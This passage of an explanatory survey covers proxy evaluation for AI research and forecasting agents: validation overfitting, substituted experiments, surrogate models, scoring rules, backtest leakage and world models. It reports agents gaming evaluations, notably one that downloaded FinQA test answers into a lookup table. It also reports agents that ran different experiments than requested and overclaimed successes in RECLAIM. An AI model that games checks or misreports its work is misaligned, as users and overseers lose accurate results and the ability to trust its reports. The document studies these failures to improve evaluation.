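for all $M$ resulting models at once. With up to 50 submissions, the seventh improvement can come about in roughly 14 million ways, because the first submission always counts as an improvement and the other six can fall anywhere among the remaining 49. With 5,000 examples and an overall confidence of 95%, the bound for that model is 4.7 percentage points. It is 2.4 points for the first model, which owes nothing to feedback. The bound grows slowly because $M$ appears inside a logarithm.

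The same formula gives only a loose bound for the written descriptions, so the case for them depends on the experiments. If a language model has a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are so many possible 32-token messages that the bound with 5,000 examples is about 20 points.

To check whether the test detects overfitting, Bertran and colleagues gave explorers the validation examples and told them to maximise the validation score by any means. Some explorers trained on the examples. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation result was more than 10% better than the held-out result. Reproducers with 128-token descriptions fell short at all 38 of these checkpoints and at 6 of the other 64.

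The overfitting was deliberate and extreme, so the perfect detection rate may not hold for milder cases. Even if the error rates stayed the same, only about 36% of alarms would be correct if 5% of checkpoints were overfitted.

Together with AIRA₂, these results suggest that agents seldom overfit a fixed validation set that they can't see. The validation and held-out results of Bertran's explorers stayed close over as many as several hundred attempts. But the results also show that agents with access to validation examples can overfit badly, at least when someone urges them to, so visible labels could have caused some of the trouble in the older systems.

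Neither hidden labels nor compression stops an agent from looking up publicly available answers. Hambardzumyan and colleagues also ran AIRA₂ on 20 research tasks, and it beat the best published result on 11. When they read the code, they found problems in five of the 11. In one of the five, a set of questions about financial reports called FinQA, the agent had downloaded the original dataset, extracted the test answers and built a lookup table. It scored a perfect 1.0, compared with a published best of 0.78. A compressed description would not expose this if the reproducer had internet access, because "download the answers and look them up" takes very few tokens.

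### Smaller and altered experiments

A validation score at least comes from the model the user will get. When training that model costs millions, researchers often experiment on something cheaper and assume that the result carries over. König, Pawelczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research*, analyse what can go wrong. They start from the effect that the researcher wants to know,

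$$\tau(a, y; \psi) = \mathbb{E}[y(a) \mid \psi] - \mathbb{E}[y(\varnothing) \mid \psi],$$

where $\psi$ is the full recipe for training a model, $a$ is a change to it, and $y$ is the outcome, such as a benchmark score. The effect is the average outcome with the change minus the average outcome without it. An agent can save money by replacing the recipe, the change or the outcome.

Training a smaller model substitutes a smaller recipe for the full-size one. Even a sound experiment can then mislead, because the effect may differ at full size. König and colleagues call this a threat to *external validity*. Extrapolating from small models sometimes works very well, and they cite Bi and colleagues, who predicted the performance of a model with 67 billion parameters from models trained with a thousandth of the compute. Extrapolation often fails when something besides size changes, such as the mix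 of training data. If an ability appears only above a certain size, experiments on smaller models can't measure it.

A trial at one size can lead you to pick the wrong method even when both methods improve smoothly. Suppose that at $s$ times the size of the first trial, method A has a loss of $3.0\,s^{-0.05}$ and method B a loss of $3.1\,s^{-0.06}$, where lower is better.

| Size relative to the first trial | Method A | Method B |
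|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.00 | 3.10 |
| 10 | 2.67 | 2.70 |
| 100 | 2.38 | 2.35 |

An agent that ran only the smallest trial would choose A, and repeating that trial would make it more confident in the wrong choice. In a second trial ten times the size, A still leads, but its lead shrinks from 0.10 to 0.03, which is a reason to expect B to win in a larger run. That expectation assumes that both trends continue, and König and colleagues stress that only larger experiments can confirm it.

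An experiment that replaces the intended change or outcome with a different one may answer a different question, which König and colleagues call a threat to *construct validity*. For example, privacy researchers want to know how much a language model reveals about the documents in its original training data. Retraining the model is too expensive, so they often take a finished model and train it further on the documents of interest. The original training typically uses each document about once, but the further training often repeats them many times, which makes the model more likely to memorise them. This experiment therefore tends to overstate the leak, and a developer who relies on it may sacrifice performance for protection the model didn't need.

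An outcome that is quicker to measure carries the same risk as a surrogate endpoint in medicine. To save time, researchers may run a model on a small part of a benchmark and predict its full score from the result. König and colleagues cite evidence that such predictions fail for the strongest models, which are the ones a search for the best model needs to find.

### Fast surrogates for physical measurements

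In chemistry and materials science, evaluating a candidate may require a laboratory test or a long simulation. An agent can instead use a *surrogate model*, which is trained on earlier measurements and predicts new ones almost instantly. Such a model is prone to extremal failure because it can be badly wrong about candidates unlike those in its training data.

Li, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *TRIAGE-PIEVO*, studied agents that propose candidates and also keep a list of principles about what makes a good one. The principles guide later proposals, so one false result can misdirect the rest of the run. Their system, Triage-PiEvo, allows a surprising result to change the principles only after three checks:

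1. It repeats the same evaluation, to rule out a momentary fault.
2. It evaluates the candidate with a different instrument or evaluator.
3. It uses an independent evaluator to test whether the principle holds on held-out cases.

To test this, Li and colleagues built an artificial environment with a flawed surrogate. Raising one physically meaningless property of a candidate pushed its surrogate score above 0.90, while its true score fell below 0.40. Each agent had 24 rounds.

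| Agent | Exploits admitted per run | Surrogate score | True score |
|---|---|---|---|
| PiEvo, an earlier system without the checks | 5.33 | 0.894 | 0.435 |
| Triage-PiEvo with the checks removed | 6.00 | 0.932 | 0.408 |
| Triage-PiEvo | 0 | 0.748 | 0.644 |

Anyone who chose among these agents by surrogate score would have picked the one with the worst true score. Repeating the evaluation would not have revealed the error, since a surrogate makes the same mistake each time. A second surrogate that learned from similar data may share the mistake. Li and colleagues planted such shared errors in related tests, and only the check on held-out cases caught them. On more realistic tasks, wrong changes to the principles rose from 4.8% to 34.5% without that check, and to 45.8% when the system counted a repeat of the same evaluation as independent evidence.

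The zero in the table is weak evidence for the checks, because Li and colleagues designed both the checks and the flaw. They acknowledge that the perfect results in their related tests follow from the logic of the checks and the kinds of fault they planted. The checks also begin only when a result differs from the agent's prediction by more than a set amount, so an exploit that raised the score in small steps might never trigger them. The third check needs an evaluator without the surrogate's flaw, so in a real laboratory the agent would still need some proper measurements.

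### When the agent runs a different experiment

A smaller trial or a surrogate model can be a sensible choice, but the user has to know about it. An agent that reports the result as though it had run the requested experiment has answered a different question without telling the user.

In *RECLAIM*, Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues (2026) asked agents to reproduce results from 100 machine learning papers. Papers tend to emphasise their largest experiment, so the researchers instead chose the experiment in each paper that needed the fewest resources but still supported the central claim. For a paper on adapting models that process images and text, the agent had to reach 79.42% accuracy on one set of satellite images, within a stated tolerance. The researchers took this target from the paper's reported results and fixed it before any agent started, so nobody could choose an easier one after seeing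 how the work went.

The agents could use any method that was faithful to the paper, including one of their own. But an auditing model traced each reported number to the computation that produced it, and an agent scored zero if it reported a proxy value in place of the target value. The auditor's verdicts on whether a run had succeeded agreed fairly well with human graders' verdicts.

In one run by DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the paper's scoring program needed more memory than the agent had, so the agent rewrote it and checked the new version against the original. That check gave readers a reason to trust the replacement. In another run by the same model, the agent replaced a software package it couldn't install with its own version and never validated it, and the auditor disqualified the result. Agents that succeeded usually ran the paper's own program. When they changed the code, they disclosed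 the change and showed that it did not alter the measured calculation.

Substitution was a common way to fail. Four agents made 400 attempts and reproduced 73 results. The researchers used a model to label the main cause of each failure, and it attributed 46 to running the wrong experiment and another 38 to measuring the wrong released model or file. Many of these may have been honest mistakes, because the agents had to infer the target experiment's exact settings from the paper. The labels also don't show whether the agent disclosed the change.

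Failed attempts used only 29% of their compute allowance on average, so lack of compute does not explain most of the failures. The agents' reports of their results were unreliable. They claimed 128 successes, including 43 by MiniMax-M2.7, but the auditor confirmed only 10 of MiniMax-M2.7's runs.

A user can prevent much of this by stating before the run which parts of an experiment the agent may change. Suppose someone asks whether adding mathematical texts to the original training data would make a large model reason better. The agent can't run that experiment, so it takes a small model that has already been trained and trains it further on the texts. Because it has changed both the size of the model and the stage at which the texts are added, the result may not hold for the large model. If the user agrees to these changes in advance, the experiment is a pilot study. If the agent can't ask,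 it can still report that further training improved the small model's score by 4 points, and that it has not tested adding the texts to the original training data or using them with a large model.

The timing of a substitution also matters. An agent may switch to a smaller dataset because the full one won't fit in memory, which is a reason that doesn't depend on the result. But if it switches after the full dataset gave a disappointing result, it is selecting for a good outcome, and its report needs to include the disappointing result too.

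## Forecasts scored before the outcome is known

A forecaster needs feedback to improve, but the event that settles a forecast may be years away, and some forecasts are never settled. For example, if a government never adopts a policy, no one can check an estimate of how many deaths it would have prevented. An agent or its developer can instead score the forecast against other forecasts or a noisy signal, or practise on past events whose outcomes are known.

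### Proper scoring rules

Let $f$ be the forecast probability of an event, and let $y$ be 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The *Brier loss* is $(f-y)^2$, so lower is better. A forecast of 0.7 loses 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't. A forecaster who believes the probability is $p$ and reports $f$ expects a loss of

$$p(1-f)^2 + (1-p)f^2 = (f-p)^2 + p(1-p).$$

The last term doesn't depend on the report, so the expected loss is smallest when $f = p$. A scoring rule is *strictly proper* if only the honest report has the best expected score. The absolute error $|f-y|$ is not proper because it rewards exaggeration. A forecaster who believes 0.7 expects an absolute error of 0.42 from reporting 0.7 but only 0.30 from reporting 1.

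Even with a proper scoring rule, one outcome reveals little about the quality of a forecast. If the true probability is always 0.7, a forecaster who says 0.7 has an expected Brier loss only 0.01 lower than one who says 0.6. This difference reaches twice its standard error only after about 340 independent questions.

Waiting for that many outcomes is often impractical. *Proper Proxy Scoring Rules* (Witkowski, Atanasov and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of an intelligence agency that wants to hire good forecasters and can't wait for enough events to resolve. A reward that depends on the outcome can also distort the forecast. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (Lehmann, 2025) points out that an employee whose firm pays for forecasts at the end of the quarter should always report a zero risk of bankruptcy, because a bankrupt firm won't pay.

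### Scoring against a crowd

*Proxy scoring* replaces the outcome with another forecast. The organiser collects many forecasts on a question, combines them into one probability $c$, and gives each forecaster a loss of $(f-c)^2$. A forecaster who doesn't know $c$ but expects it to average $m$ has an expected loss of

$$(f-m)^2 + \mathrm{Var}(c),$$

so the best report is $m$. The rule is therefore strictly proper only if the crowd forecast is unbiased, meaning that it equals the true probability on average. If forecasters expect the crowd to be 10 points too high, each does best to report a probability that is 10 points too high.

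A simple average $\bar f$ tends to be too close to 0.5. Witkowski and colleagues therefore push it outwards, or *extremise* it, with the formula

$$c = \frac{\bar f^{\,\alpha}}{\bar f^{\,\alpha} + (1-\bar f)^{\alpha}}.$$

With $\alpha = 2$, an average of 0.7 becomes about 0.84. They tested this on 5,728 forecasts by 426 people from the Good Judgment Project, a large geopolitical forecasting tournament. The proxy scores predicted how accurate forecasters would be on other questions almost as well as scores based on real outcomes, at least when there were few questions. A likely reason is that a crowd forecast of 0.7 doesn't have the randomness of a single outcome.

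Crowd-based scores can also improve the crowd forecast. Wang, Liu and Chen (2019), in *Forecast Aggregation via Peer Prediction*, used five such scores to find the best forecasters in 14 datasets without using any outcomes. Averaging only the top scorers' forecasts was more consistently accurate than four standard ways of combining everyone's forecasts.

Both studies applied the scores to existing forecasts, so they show that closeness to the crowd indicates skill when nobody is rewarded for being close. With such a reward, a forecaster whose private information implies a probability of 0.9 would score better by reporting something near the crowd's 0.6.

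| Report | Loss against the crowd | Expected loss against the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6, the crowd's forecast | 0 | 0.18 |
| 0.9, the honest forecast | 0.09 | 0.09 |

The proxy penalises a forecaster for using information that the crowd lacks. It also assigns no loss to a forecaster who makes the same mistake as everyone else. An agent trained on such a score would learn to predict the crowd's forecast.

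*ForecastBench* (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024) limited this problem by using the crowd only temporarily. The benchmark compares forecasts by AI systems and people, partly on questions from prediction markets and forecasting sites. Under its rules as of February 2025, a forecast on an open question from these sites was scored by its squared distance from the previous day's crowd forecast. Once the question resolved, the outcome replaced the crowd forecast. The organisers' reason was that crowd forecasts tend to approach the truth as the resolution date gets closer.

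Under these rules, a model that copied the crowd could do very well on questions that were still open. If a model gave no forecast, the organisers filled in the crowd's forecast as of the due date, so that other entrants couldn't gain an advantage by copying it from a website. The final scores don't have this weakness, but they can take years. A developer who chose between two models on their provisional scores could reject the one with better information.

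### Asking one group to predict another

A crowd score is permanent when no outcome will ever replace it. In *Reciprocal Scoring*, Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) wanted forecasts of how many COVID-19 deaths a mask mandate would prevent. Comparing expected deaths in worlds with and without a mandate would mislead, because governments are more likely to impose one when many people are dying. The researchers instead asked for expected deaths if the government imposed the mandate immediately and if it did not, with everything else held equal, but nobody can observe both results.

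*Reciprocal scoring* works as follows:

1. The organiser recruits people with strong forecasting records and divides them into two independent teams.
2. Each forecaster predicts the median forecast of the other team.
3. The closer the prediction, the larger the prize.

If forecasters expect the other team to research the question carefully, their best strategy is to do the same. But they would be rewarded equally for agreeing if nobody did any work. Karger and colleagues imagine three people who estimate how many people pandemics will kill in the next century and win a prize only if their answers match. They could all say zero, all say 100 million after a quick search, or all say 500 million after serious modelling. In each case, nobody would gain by being the only one to change their answer. If everyone knows that at least one of the three always works hard, and expects careful work to lead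 them all to the same answer, then only the careful answer is stable.

To test the method, Karger and colleagues recruited 1,284 people online and randomly assigned them to three groups. Each group worked on ten forecasting tasks with known or eventually observable answers. One group was scored against the outcomes with a proper scoring rule. Another was scored reciprocally, on how well it predicted the forecasts of *superforecasters*, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. Both were more accurate than the control group, which was not rewarded for accuracy. Reciprocal scoring gave slightly less accurate forecasts than proper scoring, but the difference was not statistically significant. Lehmann notes that the reciprocal group spent as much time and consulted as many sources as the proper-scoring group.

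Lehmann also points out that this experiment didn't test the two-team method. Participants predicted the forecasts of a separate group of experts, who were not predicting them in return and were scored on real outcomes. Participants may have assumed that the experts were nearly always right, which would make trying to match them the same as trying to be right. Two teams of equal skill, each guessing what the other will say, might behave differently.

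In a second study, two teams of superforecasters predicted each other's estimates of how 13 US policies would affect COVID-19 deaths. The teams' median estimates were fairly similar, and Karger and colleagues consider the resulting recommendations sound even in hindsight. But the teams were rewarded for agreeing, so their agreement isn't independent evidence that they were right.

Karger and colleagues acknowledge that forecasters may be lazy, may shift their forecasts to match a bias they expect in the other team, or may ignore information they think the other team lacks. They suggest using large teams to address the last problem. If each of 50 people has an independent 10% chance of finding a fact, the chance that the whole team misses it is only 0.5%. If each has a 1% chance, the whole team misses it about 61% of the time, and anyone who does find it must still persuade enough teammates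 to move the median. Large teams therefore help much more with information that is moderately hard to find than with information that requires real expertise. Adding copies of one AI model would help even less than adding people, because the copies would tend to miss the same facts.

People can also learn to exploit rewards for agreement. Lehmann describes an experiment by Gao, Mao and Chen in which players repeatedly saw a private signal, reported it, and earned money according to how their reports compared with other players'. They soon coordinated on false reports that paid more, and were less truthful than players on fixed pay. The game made such coordination unusually easy, and honest reporting took no effort, so fixed pay may have worked better than it would in real forecasting. After reviewing more than 25 methods for eliciting beliefs that nobody can verify, Lehmann concludes that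 the evidence is still too weak to recommend them for use in science, policy or business.

### Correcting for a noisy signal

Forecasters sometimes have an early signal of the outcome, such as a preliminary report that an event has happened. Scoring forecasts against the signal as if it were the outcome would teach forecasters to predict the signal. *Surrogate Scoring Rules and a Uniform Dominant Truth Serum* (Liu and Chen, 2018) shows how to correct the score if the signal's error rates are known.

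Let $z$ be the signal, with 1 for "happened" and 0 for "didn't happen". It misses a share $e_1$ of true events and falsely reports a share $e_0$ of non-events. Write $L_1$ and $L_0$ for the losses that a forecast deserves if the event does and doesn't happen. The aim is to find two corrected losses, $\varphi_1$ for a positive signal and $\varphi_0$ for a negative one, that average to the right loss in both cases:

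$$(1-e_1)\,\varphi_1 + e_1\,\varphi_0 = L_1, \qquad e_0\,\varphi_1 + (1-e_0)\,\varphi_0 = L_0.$$

Solving these equations gives

$$\varphi_1 = \frac{(1-e_0)L_1 - e_1 L_0}{1-e_1-e_0}, \qquad \varphi_0 = \frac{(1-e_1)L_0 - e_0 L_1}{1-e_1-e_0}.$$

Take a forecast of 0.7, so that $L_1 = 0.09$ and $L_0 = 0.49$, and a signal that misses 20% of events and falsely reports 10% of non-events. Then

$$\varphi_1 = \frac{0.9 \times 0.09 - 0.2 \times 0.49}{0.7} \approx -0.024, \qquad \varphi_0 = \frac{0.8 \times 0.49 - 0.1 \times 0.09}{0.7} \approx 0.547.$$

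If the event happens, the signal is positive 80% of the time, and the average corrected loss is $0.8 \times (-0.024) + 0.2 \times 0.547 = 0.09$. If it doesn't happen, the average corrected loss is 0.49. Both match the true Brier loss. A single corrected loss is unreliable and can even be negative, but the average over many questions is right. Without the correction, a forecaster who believed 0.7 would do best to report 0.59, the probability of a positive signal.

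The correction requires that both error rates are known and apply to the questions being scored. The signal's errors must also be unrelated to the forecast, both among events that happened and among those that didn't. If the signal missed 40% of events but the organiser assumed 20%, a forecaster who believed the probability was 0.7 would do best to report 0.5.

The signal must also be informative. If $e_1 + e_0 = 1$, it is equally likely to be positive whether or not the event happens, and the formula divides by zero. A weak signal makes the scores very noisy. With error rates of 45% each, the two corrected losses for a forecast of 0.7 are 4 points apart, although a true Brier loss is always between 0 and 1.

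When no signal has known error rates, Liu and Chen use a report by another forecaster as the signal and estimate the error rates from patterns of agreement. If a share $\pi$ of the events happen, the share of questions on which $k$ randomly chosen reports all say yes is about

$$\pi(1-e_1)^k + (1-\pi)e_0^k.$$

Measuring this for one, two and three reports gives three equations for the three unknowns. The organiser also needs to know whether more than half of the events happen, because swapping every yes and no would otherwise fit equally well. On several sets of human judgements, the resulting scores ranked people in much the same order as scores based on the true answers.

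This method assumes that forecasters' errors are independent given the truth. If they all copy the same newspaper and say yes on 31% of the questions, then any two or three of them will also agree on yes 31% of the time. This fits the equations only if $e_1 = e_0 = 0$, so the estimated error rates would be zero however unreliable the newspaper is.

A known signal can also help with choices where only one option will ever have an outcome. A company that launches one of two products never learns how the other would have sold. *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (Wang and Pfeiffer, 2023) proposes that experts forecast a signal the company already has, such as the result of a private market test. In the paper's simulation, the signal is positive for two thirds of products that would succeed and one third of those that would fail. An expert who gives a product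 a 70% chance of success should forecast a positive signal with probability 0.57, and the company can convert that back to 70%. The experts must not be able to see or influence the signal. The simulated agents learned to forecast it well, but the simulation doesn't show how people would behave.

### Backtests and leaked outcomes

In *backtesting*, a developer asks a model to forecast events that happened after its training data ends. The developer can score each forecast against the real outcome immediately, but the score is meaningful only if the model had no way to learn that outcome.

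Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, describe several ways outcomes can leak to a forecasting model. A search engine restricted to old articles can return pages that a newspaper later updated, and later events can affect the order of the results. The end date of a model's training data may also be unclear. The Qwen3 models gave inconsistent answers when asked for theirs. The researchers therefore tested only on events after the models' release, and took news from fixed monthly archives that ended at least a month before each question resolved.

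A forecasting question can reveal its own answer. Chandak and colleagues used one model to write questions from news articles and another to check them. Over 40% of the questions selected at that stage still leaked the answer, although the instructions had warned against it. When the researchers trained a forecasting model without removing these leaks, its forecasts got worse, possibly because it learned shortcuts. Subtler hints are harder to remove. One of their questions, about who "will be confirmed as the new prime minister of Ukraine by 17 July 2025", suggests that someone was confirmed by then.

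When choosing among many agents by their backtest scores, even a few leaked answers can change which agent is chosen. Suppose 5% of questions leak their answers. One agent doesn't exploit the leaks and has an average loss of 0.200 on both leaked and unleaked questions. Another has zero loss on the leaked questions but averages 0.205 on the rest, for an overall average of about 0.195. The second agent wins the backtest, although it will do worse on real future events.

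Ye, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Forecast-Dojo*, built an environment that controls what agents can see. It contains 1,568 resolved questions from the prediction market Polymarket and 18.8 million dated news articles. An agent forecasts each question at several past dates, searching only articles from that day or earlier, and the environment scores each forecast against the hidden outcome. Developers can rerun the same situation for a new model or use it for training. A wrong timestamp could still let in later news, so the researchers also screened the events for leaked outcomes.

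They tested 12 models on 230 events kept apart from the training questions. When the models had research tools but no memory of earlier forecasts, their average Brier loss fell from 0.670 in the first third of an event's history to 0.606 in the last third. Without tools, their forecasts did not improve. We would expect this if the gains came from new evidence and not from memorised outcomes, although it doesn't rule out all leakage. Most of these events had more than two possible outcomes, so the figures aren't comparable with losses on yes-or-no questions.

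All 12 models did worse than the market forecasts from the same dates; the best had a loss of 0.546, compared with 0.498 for the market. A model that learned to copy the market would therefore have become more accurate on these questions, even though copying adds no information to the market's forecasts. The market becomes a harmful proxy when a forecaster has something to add. The comparison may also favour the market, because it used actively traded questions and limited the models to one news archive.

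### Automated question resolution

After an event, someone still has to decide whether it satisfies the wording of the question. Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, used AI agents for this. Their system wrote 1,499 questions about late 2025. Three agents running Gemini 3 Pro researched each answer in January 2026, and an agent running Claude Opus 4.5 reviewed the questions they disagreed on.

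An expert then resolved a random 100 of the questions by hand and found four errors. Two answers were wrong, and the system had answered two other questions that it should have annulled because the required source had no data. Bosse and colleagues estimate an error rate of 4.9%, with a 95% interval from 1.6% to 9.8%. They also estimate that about 3.9% of the questions needed annulment, compared with roughly 8% on Metaculus, a forecasting site where people write the questions.

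Agreement among the agents was weaker evidence than their number suggests. The two Gemini agents with identical instructions disagreed with each other on 70 questions, and each disagreed with the third, which had different instructions, on about 100. But all three tended to trust search snippets without checking whether the question allowed that source, so a majority vote among them alone would not have annulled a single question.

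Small error rates can matter when forecasters' scores are close. Gemini 3 Pro had the best average loss on these questions, at 0.134, followed by GPT-5 at 0.149. If 2% of the yes-or-no answers were wrong, the difference between two models could change by up to 0.04, more than the 0.015 gap between these two. The effect would be that large only if the models gave opposite and completely confident forecasts on every affected question, so it is probably much smaller. But Gemini 3 Pro also did most of the resolving, and any misreading it repeated as a forecaster would have counted in its favour. Using a resolver from another company would reduce this risk.

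Resolving questions carefully by hand took an average of 13 minutes each, or about 325 hours for the whole set. A developer who doesn't have time for that can check a random sample, provided the forecaster doesn't know in advance which questions will be in it. Lehmann notes that a proper scoring rule stays proper even if it might not be applied. If 5% of forecasts are scored on a verified outcome and the rest don't count, the expected loss is 5% of the Brier loss, and the honest forecast is still the best one. The feedback is sparse, but it doesn't reward copying the crowd or sharing the resolver's mistakes.

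## Plans and open-ended work judged by simulators, simulated users and models

Unlike most forecasts, a plan changes events when it is carried out, and an agent can normally carry out only one. An agent that has to calm an angry customer can't try five approaches on that customer and keep the best, so it needs an evaluator to estimate the result of each approach in advance. Much open-ended work has a similar problem, because the people whose judgement matters are too slow or expensive to consult about every draft.

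| Evaluator | What goes in | What comes out | Errors a search finds first |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model | The current state and a proposed action | A predicted next state, which a scoring rule turns into a number | Actions whose results the model predicts too favourably |
| Recorded run | A log and one changed decision | The result in the log | Changes that would have altered everything after them |
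| Trial runs by another agent | A starting point and a proposed action | That agent's success rate | Plans that only the other agent can complete |
| Simulated user | The user's instructions and the agent's messages | Replies, and sometimes a rating | Behaviour that works only with patient, forthcoming users |
| Model judge | A plan or finished work, often with a rubric | A score and a written reason | Persuasive claims that the judge doesn't check |
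| Plan validator | A plan and a formal description of the domain | "Valid", or the first step that fails | Plans that rely on something missing from the description |

### Plans tried out in a world model

A *world model* predicts the state that will follow an action. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a survey, describes a common procedure in which the agent proposes several actions, the world model predicts the immediate result of each, and a scoring rule picks the best. *World-Model-Augmented Web Agents with Action Correction* (2026) applies this to web browsing. For each proposed action, a model predicts the next page, and a judge model scores that prediction 0, 0.5 or 1, depending on whether the action seems to fail, partly complete the task or complete it. Neither model has access to the real next page, so a high score may come from a wrong prediction.

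A planner drops actions that its world model underrates but may choose ones that it overrates. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) therefore describes a planner as an adversary of its own model, although the failure is extremal and needs no second party. According to *CriticJEPA* (2026), a search that adjusts actions freely can drift towards unfamiliar ones for which the model's predictions are too optimistic. In that paper, using the world model mainly to judge proposed plans improved control without changing the model.

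Errors also build up when a model predicts from its own predictions. Ni, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Single-Actor Environments to Multi-Actor Event Worlds*, measured this in Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players write their orders in secret and a program can compute the true result from the rules. Given every player's orders and the true previous board, a fine-tuned Qwen3-8B model predicted the fifth board exactly 68.8% of the time. This fell to 13.2% when the model worked from its own earlier predictions. For comparison, five independent predictions, each with a 68.8% chance of being right, would all be right about 15% of the time. Mei, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *R-WoM*, found a similar pattern in computer use, where language models predicted the next state well but got rapidly worse on whole procedures.

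Planning fewer steps ahead limits these errors, but the planner may then fail to find a way to reach a distant goal. In *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models* (2026), a planner that predicted five steps at a time and never observed the real outcome succeeded in 23% of episodes. Letting it observe the real outcome after every step, so that it could correct errors, raised this to 30%. Predicting thirty steps ahead without these observations helped more, raising success to 36%, but took six times as much computation.

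### Plans that depend on other people

A plan is harder to evaluate if other people will respond to it. Ni and colleagues had an agent play Diplomacy in a game simulated by a language model, then gave the same orders in the real game. The agent succeeded if, after ten phases, it held at least as many supply centres (the territories that players compete for) as at the start.

| World model | Other players' orders | Success inside the model | Success of the same orders in the real game |
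|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Given | 55.6% | 50.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | Not given | 82.8% | 42.2% |
| GPT-6-Sol | Given | 41.0% | 41.4% |
| GPT-6-Sol | Not given | 83.6% | 39.8% |

The same agent succeeded 65.0% of the time when it played directly in the real game. It had an advantage over the replayed orders, which were fixed, because it could react to the real board in every phase. Even so, both models overestimated its success rate by about 18 points when they did not have the other players' orders.

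When the agent chose among more candidate orders, the world model's predicted gain kept rising, but the real gain did not. One likely reason is that the model predicts different responses from the other players for each candidate. Ni and colleagues also changed the agent's orders in ways that made no difference to the next board. Without the other players' orders, Qwen3-8B predicted a difference in 59.6% of these cases, compared with 29.4% when it had them. A candidate can therefore be chosen because the model happened to predict helpful responses to it. Ni and colleagues recommend planning against a range of possible responses. Using the same range for every candidate would also make the comparison fairer, as a fixed validation set does in experiments.

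No realistic world model can rule out such errors entirely. Let $J_T(\pi)$ be the expected total reward of a policy $\pi$, a rule for choosing actions, when the world behaves according to $T$. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) defines a model $\hat T$ as *exploitable* if there are two policies with

$$J_T(\pi) > J_T(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_{\hat T}(\pi') > J_{\hat T}(\pi),$$

so that the better policy looks worse in the model. If the agent may use any policy, including ones that change over time, every model that ranks policies differently from the real world is exploitable, apart from trivial cases where all policies have the same value. The proof establishes that a reversal exists, but not that it is large or that a planner will find it. The paper also defines a relaxed version of exploitation and derives a planning horizon within which it cannot occur.

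### Replays of recorded runs

Some systems switch from one language model to another partway through a task. To avoid new runs, a developer can estimate the effect of a switch from logs by assuming the second model would do as well after the switch as it did in its own recorded run. A search that uses these estimates will favour a model whose recorded run went well, even if that success depended on choices the model made before the switch point.

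*The Replay Gap* (Gonuguntla, 2026) tested this approach by resuming coding runs at chosen points with a different model. After an early switch, the new run matched the recorded one for only 3% of the remaining steps when a larger model took over, and 8% when a smaller one did. When the same model resumed the run, the match was 27% for the smaller model and 74% for the larger one, so switching models did not cause all of the mismatch.

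Predictions from the logs were wrong in all five cases that mattered. Three switches that were predicted to fail succeeded, and two that were predicted to succeed failed. There were only five such cases because the models on their own solved at most 3% of the tasks. The patches predicted from the logs also bore almost no resemblance to the ones the agents wrote.

### Repairs chosen by a different agent

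When an agent fails, a developer may look for the step that went wrong and a better action to put there. Liao and Liang (2026), in *Repairs for Whom?*, compared ways of choosing such a repair. If $h$ is the history before action $a$, the value of replacing $a$ with $a'$ is

$$R_e = p_e(h, a') - p_e(h, a),$$

where $p_e$ is the chance that agent $e$ succeeds from there. The value depends on $e$ because that agent has to carry out all the later steps.

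For the baseline, Liao and Liang tested each candidate repair in five trial runs with the deployed agent, the one that would use the repair, and chose a repair based on those runs. They then measured how much value the deployed agent lost when a substitute made the choice. They measured the loss on separate runs so that lucky trials could not inflate the baseline. The agents worked in ALFWorld, a set of text-based household tasks, and WebShop, a simulated online store. The losses below are in success probability for ALFWorld and in reward, on a scale from 0 to 1, for WebShop.

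| Deployed agent | Evaluator | Loss in ALFWorld | Loss in WebShop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-14B, a larger model | 0.25 | 0.07 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.07 | 0.08 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | 0.10 | 0.17 |
| Either | One run of the same agent with randomness turned off | 0.08–0.13 | 0.06–0.13 |

The larger model caused the biggest loss in ALFWorld but not in WebShop, where the possible benefit was also smaller. For the 7B agent, choosing repairs by its own trial runs beat random choice by 0.71 in ALFWorld and 0.16 in WebShop. Using the larger model instead lost 36% of that benefit in ALFWorld and 45% in WebShop.

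The larger model often succeeded without help where the smaller one needed it, so a repair that the smaller model needed could seem to add nothing when tested on the larger one. In one run, the best repair for the 7B agent was to go to the fridge at the first step. The 14B model already succeeded from that point without help, and benefited most from the same action at step 20.

This accounts for only part of the loss. In 41 of the 60 ALFWorld runs, the larger model succeeded less than half the time without a repair at the step where the 7B agent most needed one, and the loss in those runs was still 0.17. The two models also benefited from different repairs. Liao and Liang ran new trials on 37 cases where the models' choices had differed. Each model did better with its own choice, the 7B agent by 0.33 and the 14B model by 0.18. Because the researchers selected only cases of disagreement, the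 results show that opposite preferences exist but not how common they are.

More trial runs by the larger model helped only slowly. In ALFWorld, twenty of its runs per candidate led to repairs worth 0.63 to the 7B agent. A single run by the 7B agent itself did equally well, and five led to repairs worth 0.82. Even a newer version of the same agent, trained for one round on successful repairs, was a poor evaluator. It lost 0.55 to 0.60 when it chose repairs for the older version, mostly because it benefited about equally from repairs that made a large difference to the older version.

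A proxy for a plan's success should therefore match whoever will carry out the plan, and greater ability in the proxy doesn't make up for a mismatch. The deployed agents were small models of 2 to 8 billion parameters, so the losses may differ for stronger agents. A different model can still be useful for suggesting actions. When Liao and Liang held the step constant in ALFWorld, the 14B model and Llama chose the same repair as the 7B agent in 86% to 90% of cases.

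### Simulated users

Developers of customer-service agents often use a second language model to play the customer. This model receives a customer's details and goal, and replies to each of the agent's messages. In the τ-bench family of benchmarks, a program then usually checks whether the agent left the company's database in the right state.

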